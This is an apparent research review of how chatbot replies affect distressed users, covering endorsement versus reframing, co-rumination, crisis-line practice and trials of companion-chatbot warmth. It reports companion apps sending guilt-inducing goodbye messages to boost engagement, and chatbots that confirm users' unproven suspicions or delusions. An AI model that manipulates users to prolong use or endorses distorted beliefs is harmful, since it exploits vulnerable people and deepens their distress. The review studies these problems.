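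Agreement can also hurt. Someone whose father has died might write that he would be alive if they had made him see a doctor. A reply like "It makes sense that you feel guilty" is meant to validate the feeling, but a grieving person may hear that they *are* guilty. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, gives its lowest rating to replies that endorse such painful beliefs, as when a user says they are destined to be alone forever and the chatbot agrees that they probably will be. It favors acknowledging the feeling and then offering another view as a question the user is free to decline. It also marks down replies that are correct but cold, such as telling a user who feels like a failure how many projects they finished this month.

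### What the replies contained

Chi and colleagues collected 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two for venting and two for seeking advice. They left out posts that used words such as "venting" or "advice", so a model would have to infer what the person wanted from the rest of the post. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer and once as a licensed therapist. Two models from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the replies. Both gave usable ratings for 8,930 replies.

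Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies, each reframing behaviour in at least 68%, and each endorsing behaviour in between 19% and 40%. The two personas changed this mixture by the following amounts, in standard deviations (how much replies typically differ from one another).

| Change from the default | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
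| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas were more comforting than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. Most of these shifts are small, and the friend's drop in reframing is tiny. The friend stated an unproven interpretation as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist, and sided with the writer's moral judgement 7 points more often. Differences in length do not explain this gap in endorsement, which grew when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length. The therapist's advantage in soothing was no longer reliable after that adjustment.

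The therapist result is more useful for developers because it shows that a model can comfort users more without agreeing with them more. A two-sentence instruction made the model more comforting than its default and slightly less inclined to agree. An earlier comparison, which included GPT-5.3 and used an older version of the measures, found shifts in the same direction.

Emotional amplification appeared in 18.6% of replies and did not differ reliably between personas. The most common endorsing behaviour appeared in about 40%. Even if every amplifying reply also contained that behaviour, more than half of the replies that contained it would have endorsed the user's view without amplifying the user's emotions. A developer who searched for angry or dramatic language would miss these calm endorsements.

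Replies also varied with what the writer seemed to want. Replies to venting posts were more soothing than replies to advice-seeking posts (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsing (by 0.31). The gap in endorsement between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. The way people vent may partly explain this. Chi and colleagues compared posts by 14,040 people who had written in both kinds of community, and found that the same people used much more all-or-nothing language when venting. A chatbot has more to agree with in "She always does this" than in "Should I talk to her?" So the people who most want someone to listen may also be the most likely to have their interpretation confirmed. The difference in replies is only an association, however, because the venting and advice-seeking posts in that sample mostly came from different authors.

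### What readers noticed

To check the automated ratings, Chi and colleagues asked two clinically trained people to rate 60 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed well about soothing (0.80) and reframing (0.69) but much less about endorsement (0.40). The models' ratings matched the experts' average reasonably well on all three (0.63 to 0.72).

They also recruited 94 American adults without clinical training. Each read one post and its three replies without knowing that a model had written the replies. In 60% of the cases where both experts agreed that a particular endorsing behaviour was present, a majority of the lay raters noticed it. The raters seldom saw endorsement where both experts saw none. They rated the three versions about equally helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

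The 60% figure is rough because it comes from 18 of 30 instances, and the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Lay raters caught only slightly more of the reframing (67%), so endorsement may not be uniquely hard to see. Their average ratings of endorsement also agreed with the experts' average about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Some of the difficulty probably lies in the concept, since raters have to decide what counts as a guess before they can judge whether a reply has stated one as fact.

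The helpfulness ratings are more robust. If readers find a reply that confirms someone's suspicions about as helpful as one that questions them, a developer will find it hard to tell from their ratings that a model has started confirming suspicions more often. But these readers were judging replies to a stranger's troubles. Experiments on interpersonal conflict, discussed later, show how people respond when a chatbot takes their side.

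Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post. In a longer conversation, the model's consistency with its earlier replies could worsen the problem, or a user's corrections could reduce it. They also did not measure the people who wrote the posts, so the study cannot show that endorsement left anyone angrier or more certain. They think this effect is plausible, largely by analogy with a habit that psychologists have studied in teenage friendships.

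### Closer friends, more distress

The psychologist Amanda Rose named this habit co-rumination in 2002. It means discussing problems excessively with another person, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings they cause. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who repeatedly go over a girl's fight with her boyfriend from every angle. In Rose's survey of 608 schoolchildren, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

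Unhappy children have more problems to discuss, so a single survey can't show whether the unhappiness or the discussion came first. *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* followed 274 pairs of friends for six months. Depressive symptoms spread from one friend to the other. Among the adolescents, co-rumination (going over problems together again and again) partly explained this, but ordinary self-disclosure did not. Telling a friend about a problem doesn't seem to spread these symptoms, but repeatedly going over it together may.

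The same friendship can both help and harm. In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, adolescents who felt better supported by their best friend were less anxious than their earlier distress would predict, while those who co-ruminated more were more anxious. The two associations were almost equally strong (standardized coefficients of −0.20 and 0.19). Some of the harm may arise during the conversation. According to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, co-ruminating increases anger, sadness or nervousness, particularly when neither friend tries to move on to a distraction or a solution.

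A genuine grievance does not remove the risk. Huang, Bullock and colleagues, in *Co-rumination with friends exacerbates association between peer victimization and adjustment in adolescence*, studied 282 adolescents in rural China and found a stronger link between being bullied and worse adjustment among those who co-ruminated with friends. For the tenant with the photographs, this suggests a chatbot could be right to agree about the landlord and still do harm by returning to the subject every evening.

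Other findings on co-rumination are more favorable. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* found that, in a representative sample of adults, people who co-ruminated more were more anxious but no more depressed or stressed, and reported greater well-being overall. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017) followed 526 adolescents and found that co-ruminating with online friends seemed to protect the most socially anxious from depression. That result is especially relevant to chatbots, which also offer on-screen conversation to people who may find it hard to talk face to face.

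Studies of co-rumination are also an imperfect guide to the effects of endorsement, because they do not separate repetition from agreement. Two friends can rehash a quarrel for hours while disagreeing about who was at fault. The studies' firmest lesson for chatbots is that feeling close to one is poor evidence that a user feels better. A chatbot may also make repetition easier, since a friend eventually gets tired or changes the subject.

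### Experiments on feeling understood

Laboratory experiments come closer to testing individual replies. Many draw on dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with severe difficulty managing their emotions. Its founder, Marsha Linehan, defined validation as communicating that a person's responses make sense in their situation, which does not mean approving of everything. Erikson (2011) explains in *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity* that in this tradition, supporting dysfunctional behaviour counts as invalidating, even when the support is warm and well meant.

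In an experiment published in 2011, Shenk and Fruzzetti gave 70 college students a stressful mental arithmetic task and randomly assigned them to receive validating or invalidating comments about how they felt. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, report that negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance (which rises with arousal) all increased in the invalidated students. In the validated students, heart rate fell and negative feelings did not change significantly. In a more favorable summary written before publication, Erikson writes that validation also reduced the arousal that students reported.

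The experiment had only two groups, so it could not show whether validation had helped or invalidation had hurt. *The Power of Invalidating Communication* (Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) added a third group. In this study, 90 healthy volunteers did three arithmetic tasks that were impossible to finish in time. After each task, a third of the volunteers heard validating comments, such as that lots of people had felt the same way. Another third heard that nobody else had felt that way, or that they shouldn't be so stressed. The rest described their feelings on a form and got no response.

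The validated volunteers did no better than those who filled in a form and got no response. The invalidated ones did worse than both other groups on several measures. Their heart rates rose relative to the others', they felt less safe, and they made up 8 of the 10 people who said they would not take part again. Greville-Harris and colleagues conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation. The comparison may understate the value of validation, though, because the form group already felt fairly well understood, which left little room for improvement. They rated feeling understood at 4.18 out of 5, against 4.75 in the validated group.

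The psychologist Jennifer Cheavens and two colleagues asked 307 students to recall something that had made them intensely angry, such as a theft or an unfaithful partner, and describe it to an experimenter. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) reports that some students then heard comments such as "I hear what you're saying and I understand you feel angry," while others heard "Why would that make you so angry?" The validated students' mood returned to where it had started, while the others' generally kept getting worse. Validation protected positive feelings such as curiosity and optimism, but it did not measurably reduce the anger, and the two groups did not differ significantly in negative emotion.

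Validation might even strengthen anger. Kuo and colleagues expected this because angry people already tend to feel sure of their interpretation and ready to act on it, whereas people who are sad, ashamed or afraid tend to feel unsure and withdraw. In their experiment, 126 students listened to an upsetting story about rejection and named their strongest emotion. A computer then told them that either 90% or 10% of others had felt the same. Among students who had more trouble managing their emotions, validation helped more with shame and sadness than with fear. But only 8 students named anger or disgust before receiving the validating message, far too few to test the prediction.

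These experiments only partly show whether validation can comfort someone who wanted agreement. The students in Cheavens' experiment recovered their mood after hearing that their anger was understandable, without being told that their roommate was a bad person. But none of the experiments tested outright endorsement, which might have comforted people more. The validation was also sometimes mixed with agreement. Some of Greville-Harris and colleagues' volunteers heard "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task", which also implies that the task was to blame.

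### Staying open about the story

The evidence is consistent with an assistant responding warmly to the feeling and agreeing with the story only as far as the facts allow. It might write to the employee, "You did the work and then had to watch her present it as her own. Of course you're furious. I can't tell from this whether she's trying to push you out. What else has she done?" This reply takes a clear position on the event that everyone saw and asks the employee for evidence about the rest, which might justify the suspicion.

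If the employee is willing, reframing could come next. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people used AI-written reinterpretations to work through distressing situations. Their emotional intensity fell by an average of 1.39 points on a 10-point scale, and 75% reported a decrease. These are before-and-after changes, so some of the feeling might have faded anyway. People taking part in a reframing exercise may also be more open to another interpretation than an employee who has just left the meeting.

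The main objection to withholding agreement is that it can feel like disbelief. A user who describes a betrayal may take "I can't tell whether she meant it" to mean "I don't believe you", which would make the reply invalidating regardless of intent. In medicine, Greville-Harris and colleagues describe patients with unexplained pain who felt dismissed when doctors assured them that nothing serious was wrong. When doctors called symptoms normal without addressing the worry behind them, some patients described the symptoms at greater length to make the doctor listen. A chatbot that stays noncommittal could provoke the same escalation, with the user adding accusations until it agrees.

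People who have been disbelieved before may be the most likely to react this way. In *You sure she's not making this up?*, people with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions, describe medical staff who doubted their physical pain because the patients were emotional. Someone with that history has good reason to be wary of a listener who sympathizes with the feeling but says nothing about the facts. The same would be true of someone whose partner frightens them and whose family has told them they are imagining it.

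Chi and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because readers found the therapist's replies about as helpful as the friend's, but those readers had no grievance of their own. The invalidating comments in the experiments were also harsher than the reply to the employee. They described people's feelings as abnormal or excessive, whereas the reply accepts the employee's anger and expresses uncertainty only about the manager's motives. None of these experiments tested whether an upset person would notice the difference.

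The objection is strongest against an assistant that is equally noncommittal about everything. If the tenant has dated photographs, withholding judgement about the deposit would show the kind of doubt the patients complained about. If the assistant readily agrees about the deposit, the tenant is more likely to believe it when it says it doesn't know why the landlord did it.

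## What crisis lines and de-escalation practice show

Since the 1950s, crisis line workers have been working out what to say to strangers whose lives may be in danger. Their callers can face far more serious trouble than the volunteers in the validation experiments, who were upset by arithmetic, a sad story or an old grievance. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2018), a guide to setting up a crisis line, describes the work as reducing the intensity of callers' feelings so that they can start to solve their problems. Calming callers is a means to that end, because overwhelmed people find it hard to think about what to do next.

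Many calls to crisis lines have nothing to do with suicide. According to WHO, about 35% of calls in one US study came from people in a suicidal crisis, and callers to one Australian service most often talked about family and relationships. Crisis workers therefore hear many of the same problems people bring to chatbots.

### A crisis call, step by step

*The Seven-Stage Crisis Intervention Model*, by Roberts and Ottens, sets out a sequence for crisis work, and the handout *Roberts Model with Notes* suggests what a worker might say at each stage. Suppose a man calls late at night because his wife has left him, and says he can't go on. The table condenses the sequence into six steps, with examples from the handout. The last column is an interpretation, since neither source mentions matching and lowering intensity.

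| Step | What the worker might say | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Make contact and name the feeling | "I can hear that you're feeling a lot of loneliness right now." | Matches |
| Assess the danger | "Do you feel suicidal right now?" | Neither: a plain, direct question |
| Narrow the problem | "What is one thing that we can focus on in this call?" | Lowers |
| Explore the feeling | "Of course you're angry." | Matches, then lowers if the worker reframes |
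| Agree on a plan | "Who are you going to call after this?" | Lowers |
| Close the call | "You can call us back tomorrow if you're still feeling this way" | Lowers |

Roberts and Ottens list assessing danger as the first stage but regard it as inseparable from making contact. A worker who asks questions about past attempts and medication in quick succession will learn less than one who lets the answers emerge from the caller's story.

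To narrow the problem, a crisis line worker asks a caller what made him call today. He may describe a ruined life, but he may have called because he just learned he will miss his daughter's birthday. One problem is easier to face than all of them, so the question can lower his distress without the worker telling him to calm down.

Roberts and Ottens advise workers to let callers express their feelings before challenging, "very cautiously", how they see things. In their example, a young woman has found her boyfriend with her roommate. The counsellor listens to her hurt and jealousy and waits for a suitable moment before wondering aloud whether an overdose is the most effective way of getting her point across.

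The plan is deliberately small and may cover only the next fifteen minutes. Roberts and Ottens think it works better if the caller helps make it. If the man then starts over, the handout has the worker say, "We're starting to circle back again," remind him of the plan and end the call so that he can try it.

The worker does not become more upset than the caller at any step. Workers match the caller's emotion mostly in words, since they can say "Of course you're angry" in a steady voice. De Leo, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting Traumatic Grief*, surveyed 35 current and former helpers on an Italian line for people bereaved by sudden or violent deaths. Thirteen said they relied on empathy during calls, and thirteen said they needed some emotional distance. One described listening closely while maintaining "some sort of waterproofing", so that the caller's feelings took priority over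 the helper's own.

### Whether listening is enough

Some crisis lines mainly listen, while others steer callers towards a plan. In a study published in 2007, Brian Mishara and colleagues had observers listen silently to 2,611 calls to 14 US helplines. They related the helpers' behaviour to the outcomes of 1,431 crisis calls. Callers did better when helpers showed empathy and respect, made good contact in a supportive way, and worked on the problem with the caller. Active listening techniques, such as paraphrasing and reflecting feelings, did not predict better outcomes.

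The observers also heard some very bad calls. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, report that helpers never asked about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls and fell below minimum standards in about one in six. Four helpers told their callers to go ahead and kill themselves. In two other calls, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue.

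Other studies are more favourable to listening. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle analysed 617 calls to two centres, most of which involved a fair amount of direction from the helper. They found that depression fell more when a larger share of the helper's replies were nondirective, meaning that they followed the caller's lead instead of giving advice. *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* also cites later research that linked active listening to users' satisfaction and to positive changes during the contact.

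Timing may explain some of this disagreement. In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) coded every counsellor turn in 269 online chats with suicidal adults as some mixture of listening and problem-solving. They counted a chat as resolved if, for example, the person became clearly less distressed or suicidal. Listening made up a similar share of counsellors' behaviour in the 202 resolved chats (63%) and the 67 unresolved ones (67%), but the order differed more. Both kinds of chat began mostly with listening and moved towards problem-solving, but in the unresolved chats the counsellors later turned back towards listening.

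The return to listening may result from a failing conversation rather than cause the failure. If someone rejects every suggestion, a good counsellor may well stop making them and listen again. The study therefore can't show that pressing on with a plan would have worked, but it does show why a single score for how much a helper listens can miss something important.

Counsellors may be able to lead the shift. In research on crisis counselling by text message, people talked more about the future, and more positively, after the counsellor had done so, one of the researchers told Stanford News (*Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines*). The more successful counsellors also tailored their messages to the person and the situation, which made them sound natural.

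### A randomized trial of training

The best evidence about technique comes from a trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues ran on the US national suicide prevention line in 2008 and 2009, reported in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (2013). Seventeen call centres introduced a suicide-intervention course at different times, so centres still waiting for it provided a comparison. Observers monitored 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people.

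Callers were more likely to seem better by the end of a call if they spoke to a trained counsellor. Hoffberg and colleagues report that the odds of a caller seeming less suicidal were 1.74 times as high as with untrained counsellors. The odds were 1.46 times as high for seeming less overwhelmed, 1.35 times for seeming more hopeful and 1.31 times for seeming less depressed.

SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that the trained counsellors were no more likely to build rapport, show empathy or let callers talk about their feelings. They did keep callers on the line longer, and they talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who might help. These differences accompanied the better outcomes but may not have caused them, because the trial randomized the training and not the individual techniques. But extra warmth is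 unlikely to explain the improvement if observers could detect none.

The chatbot replies that Chi and colleagues studied were usually warm, so developers may help distressed users more by improving a chatbot's questions than by adding sympathy.

### How much crisis lines help

Most research on crisis lines is much weaker than this trial. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies, rated about 80% of them at high risk of bias and judged the evidence weak overall. Many simply compare callers at the start and end of a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), for instance, assessed 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal. Their distress, including anger and anxiety, fell during the call and again over the following weeks, but only half of them took part in the follow-up. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) studied suicidal callers, and only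 35% of them took part in its follow-up.

People tend to call when they feel worst, so many would have felt somewhat better later that night or the following week even if they hadn't called. A fall in distress is therefore not evidence of damping by itself. The same problem can make a helpline look harmful. The only study that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias found that older people in Hong Kong who had used a helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of other older people. The most likely reason is that people at higher risk use helplines more.

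Averages also hide differences between calls. In a study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, which Hoffberg and colleagues also review, the urgency of the danger fell in 16% of calls, rose in about 8% and stayed the same in the rest. Helpers with more than 140 hours of experience had better results.

A newer review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), had similar findings. It covered 24 studies, most of them of telephone or text services, which consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts in the short term. The exception was a moderated online forum where suicidal people talked to one another. Of the 106 users who answered a survey, 35% felt better afterwards, 12% felt worse and 53% reported no change. This is consistent with the research on co-rumination, but such a small survey of volunteers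 can't establish why the forum did less well.

In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2025) had two experienced counsellors rate 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline. Callers ended the call less distressed when the counsellor sounded more empathic, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.44 on two of the three empathy scales and no significant correlation on the third. Callers' distress at the start was unrelated to empathy, so the counsellors were apparently not just warmer towards calmer people. But the same raters judged both empathy and distress, so a general impression that a call had gone well could have influenced both ratings.

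### Feeling worse before feeling better

Distress can rise before it falls during a conversation that helps. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* tracked the emotional tone of 6,207 people's messages during counselling sessions. The tone became more negative and then recovered in 63% of sessions, improved steadily in 19%, and deteriorated in 18%. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* found a similar pattern, though negative language rose only slightly near the beginning before declining.

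People use more painful words when explaining what happened than when saying hello. A chatbot that treated every increase as escalation and tried to calm the user might interrupt the part of the conversation that makes the later improvement possible. But people whose tone deteriorated were far more likely to leave early. Some may have left during a dip that would have passed, and others because the conversation was making them feel worse.

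### Agitated patients and people with delusions

Hospital staff face a different problem when a patient is shouting or threatening them. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, 2012), part of the Project BETA guidelines from US emergency psychiatrists, advises staff to keep a physical distance, let one person do the talking, and use short sentences that they are willing to repeat. They should also find out what the patient wants, set clear limits and offer choices. The aim is to help patients regain control of themselves.

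Under the guidance, staff also look for something they can honestly agree with. If a patient is furious because a nurse has failed three times to draw blood, another nurse can agree that it has been three times. If the patient says that the police were disrespectful, the nurse doesn't know whether this is true, but can agree that everyone deserves respect. If the patient says that anyone would be upset by the wait, the nurse can say that other people probably would be. Only the first reply accepts the patient's account of an event, and the nurse has good reason to believe it. A chatbot could answer the furious employee in the same way.

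Very little research has tested whether de-escalation works. Du and colleagues (2017) looked for randomized trials with people whose agitation came from psychosis and found none that qualified. Their review was for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In another Cochrane review, Spencer, Johnson and Smith (2018) looked at aggression without psychosis and found a single trial, of staff training in French nursing homes for people with dementia. Project BETA's advice is therefore based on clinical experience, and nobody can say with confidence which parts of it matter most.

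Clinical advice on delusions is similarly based on experience and consensus, and is usually to neither collude with the delusion nor flatly contradict it. Langlands, Jorm and colleagues (2008), in *First Aid Recommendations for Psychosis*, asked clinicians, carers and people who had experienced psychosis what a helper should do. The respondents agreed that a helper should not dismiss or argue about a delusion, and should not encourage or inflame the person's paranoia. Arguing invites the person to defend the belief and may convince them that the helper is part of a plot against them, while agreeing gives them another person's support for the belief.

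Between these extremes, a helper can respond to the fear, be honest about seeing things differently and ask about practical matters such as sleep and safety. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the wall, a chatbot might reply, "It sounds frightening to lie awake listening for that. I don't think the sounds are messages meant for you, but I can see how real this feels. When did you last get a proper night's sleep?" Gemini's reply to the man searching for Xia offered comfort but did not disagree with him.

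A chatbot probably needs to state its disagreement sooner than a nurse. A nurse can avoid the subject for one shift, knowing the patient has a doctor and a treatment plan. If a chatbot discusses the wall every night for a month without giving an opinion, the user could reasonably conclude that it believes them. A vague answer to a direct question is likely to have the same effect.

### Which techniques suit a chatbot

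People who call a crisis line have chosen to talk about a crisis and expect to be asked about suicide, unlike someone who asks a chatbot to improve an angry email. Asking everyone is sensible on a line where a third of calls come from people in a suicidal crisis. The proportion is surely far lower among people using a general chatbot, so most of those asked wouldn't need the question, and it would soon feel like the unwanted concern that users disliked in GPT-5.2 Instant. But when someone says they can't go on, a chatbot can still ask plainly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, instead of replying with vague sympathy or a telephone number alone.

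Opening with calming exercises is a poorer choice. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* describes a procedure that soothes the user through gentle conversation, guided deep breathing or meditation before establishing trust. Roberts and Ottens build the relationship first, which seems safer for a general chatbot because a breathing exercise offered before the user feels understood can easily sound like a way of ending the conversation. Text makes this harder, since a chatbot can't say strong words in a calm voice and has to use words alone to show that it understands how bad things are while staying steady.

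A crisis worker can also summon help. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) centres on active engagement with the caller and active rescue. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 491 callers in imminent danger, in which counsellors reported that about three quarters cooperated in keeping themselves safe. For the rest, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement. A chatbot that doesn't know who or where the user is can't send emergency services, but it can still try what worked with the majority, such as helping the user decide whom to contact and what to do until that person arrives. It also has to make human help easy to reach. Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026), in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, found that several AI mental-health apps buried it behind the chat.

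A chatbot's memory could be an advantage over most crisis lines, which treat each call as a separate session. Some lines do call people back. In one US study that Spahn and colleagues include, 79% of 550 people who received follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, though this relies on their own judgement of what they would otherwise have done. If a user planned last night to call his sister, a chatbot that remembers this could ask whether he did. It could also bring back a suspicion or grief that he had put aside for the day.

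Sympathetic listening may help frequent callers less than other callers. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* notes that Samaritans, a British listening service, is designed for one-off support, but that many people call repeatedly. In Mishara and Daigle's study, nondirective replies were associated with a greater reduction in urgency only among callers who were not regulars. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is more like a regular caller, so sympathetic listening that helps at first may help less after a month.

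Closing the conversation may therefore be the most useful technique for a chatbot to borrow, and the one it is least likely to acquire by accident. A crisis line has a practical reason to end calls, because other people are waiting, but a chatbot can talk to many people at once and will answer for as long as the user keeps writing. If the employee returns to the manager's motives for the fourth time in an evening, the chatbot could say, "We've come back to this a few times, and I don't think we can work out what she intended tonight. You've decided to ask for the meeting notes tomorrow. Is there anyone you'd like to talk to this evening?" The employee can still carry on, but the reply gives them a natural place to stop.

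## What companion chatbots do to feelings over weeks and months

Some chatbots make it harder for users to stop talking to them. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, act as friends, romantic partners or fictional people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them answered goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as ones that made the user feel guilty for leaving, and these messages increased engagement.

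A person can feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still be worse off at the end of the month. Suppose a woman worries every evening that her friends secretly dislike her, and talking to the app lowers her worry from 7 out of 10 to 4. Without the app, she might eventually have asked one of the friends, and her evening worry might have faded to 5 within a month. With the app, it still starts at 7. Each conversation has calmed her worry for the evening, but the habit has amplified it compared with what it might have been without the app. The developer wouldn't see this in her ratings, because she would rate all thirty conversations as successes.

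### How comfort can backfire

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which a kind reply can leave a person under strain worse off. One is "mirroring without containment", in which the chatbot reflects a feeling accurately but adds no structure to help the user bear it. If a widower writes that the house is too quiet, a sympathetic and possibly accurate reply might dwell on the silence, the empty chair and the years ahead, giving him two more things to grieve over. A crisis line worker might be just as sympathetic but would then ask what had made tonight so hard.

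The woman with the app is caught in "reassurance escalation", in which reassurance lowers her anxiety for a while, the anxiety returns, and she asks again. Xu and colleagues argue that repeated reassurance, which a chatbot can supply without limit, strengthens the demand for more. Sarma's example of the patient who asks ChatGPT about an ache 20 times a day fits this description. Reassurance may have this effect because each answer keeps people from finding out that they could have coped without it. The minimal model does not include this growing need for the next reply.

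The third mechanism, "premature resolution", is comforting someone before acknowledging what happened. Someone who has just described a miscarriage and reads "You will get through this" may conclude that the chatbot has not understood. Some evidence for this comes from *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot that people used repeatedly. Participants said they felt understood when the chatbot explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Their mood improved most when they began a conversation anxious or dejected, although people who start low also have the most room to improve.

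Xu and colleagues offer arguments but no data. Some accounts in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) do look like reassurance loops, in which users confided in a companion, received support and then expressed dependence. One participant kept returning with relationship difficulties and emotional struggles. Another, who had nobody else to confide in, reported feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". But people whose troubles continue will keep looking for support wherever they find it, so repeated visits do not prove that the reassurance causes them to return.

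### An experiment with warmth

The best evidence on whether warmer replies cause attachment comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that resembled the UK population. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

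The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings researchers can modify. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to what they call relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to produce five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to extremely warm (+1). They randomly assigned each participant to one version, to either emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a chatbot that either could or could not see their earlier conversations.

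The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The differences are in points on 100-point scales, except in the last two rows, which use standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
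| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but a month of these conversations had no measurable effect on their depression, anxiety or general well-being. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an average effect much larger than 0.05 SD in either direction, at least with a few minutes of use a day. Because the estimate compares chatbots with each other, it does not show that using a chatbot has no effect.

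The appeal of warmth also faded. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because they had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Over the same weeks, they became sadder about conversations ending. This sadness grew faster with warm chatbots, even though people felt less understood than at the start. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly have been an ordinary reaction to that.

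Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that this happens to one extra person for every 23 who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people discuss emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of policy with a cold one. This pattern in people's ratings is not a diagnosis. It also isn't quite emotional reliance, which means attachment that displaces relationships, obligations or other support, because participants' social health did not measurably suffer.

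Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, at +0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.28. If that is right, making such a model somewhat friendlier would increase users' attachment, but making it gushing might not.

People who discussed emotional subjects came to rely on the chatbot more (by 8.6 points) and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed policy. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the policy group's emotional health had improved and the emotional group's had not changed. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, but the comparison suggests that talking about feelings did no harm and helped less than discussing policy. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to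 most outcomes.

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test of reply gain in this area, but they varied something slightly different. They made all replies warmer, whatever state the user was in. In the minimal model, this is like adding a constant to every reply, which raises the level at which the user's feeling settles but cannot turn a stable loop into a runaway one.

### The ChatGPT trial

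MIT and OpenAI ran the other large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The model was a version of GPT-4o that predates the update OpenAI withdrew. A third of the people typed, a third spoke to a chatbot with a neutral, professional voice, and a third spoke to one with an engaging voice. Within each group, some were given personal topics, some impersonal ones, and the rest chose their own.

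Only the comparison between the two voices tests emotional style. The system prompts made one voice more expressive than the other in both wording and intonation. The text group used a different medium, and the topic groups differed in what people talked about.

Fang and colleagues' results don't suggest that emotional distance protects people. The engaging voice did about as well as the neutral one. With time spent held constant, both voice groups were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group (coefficients of −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral one) and slightly less lonely (−0.03 and −0.04). Among people who talked for longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialized less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those using text. The neutral voice also failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging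 voice.

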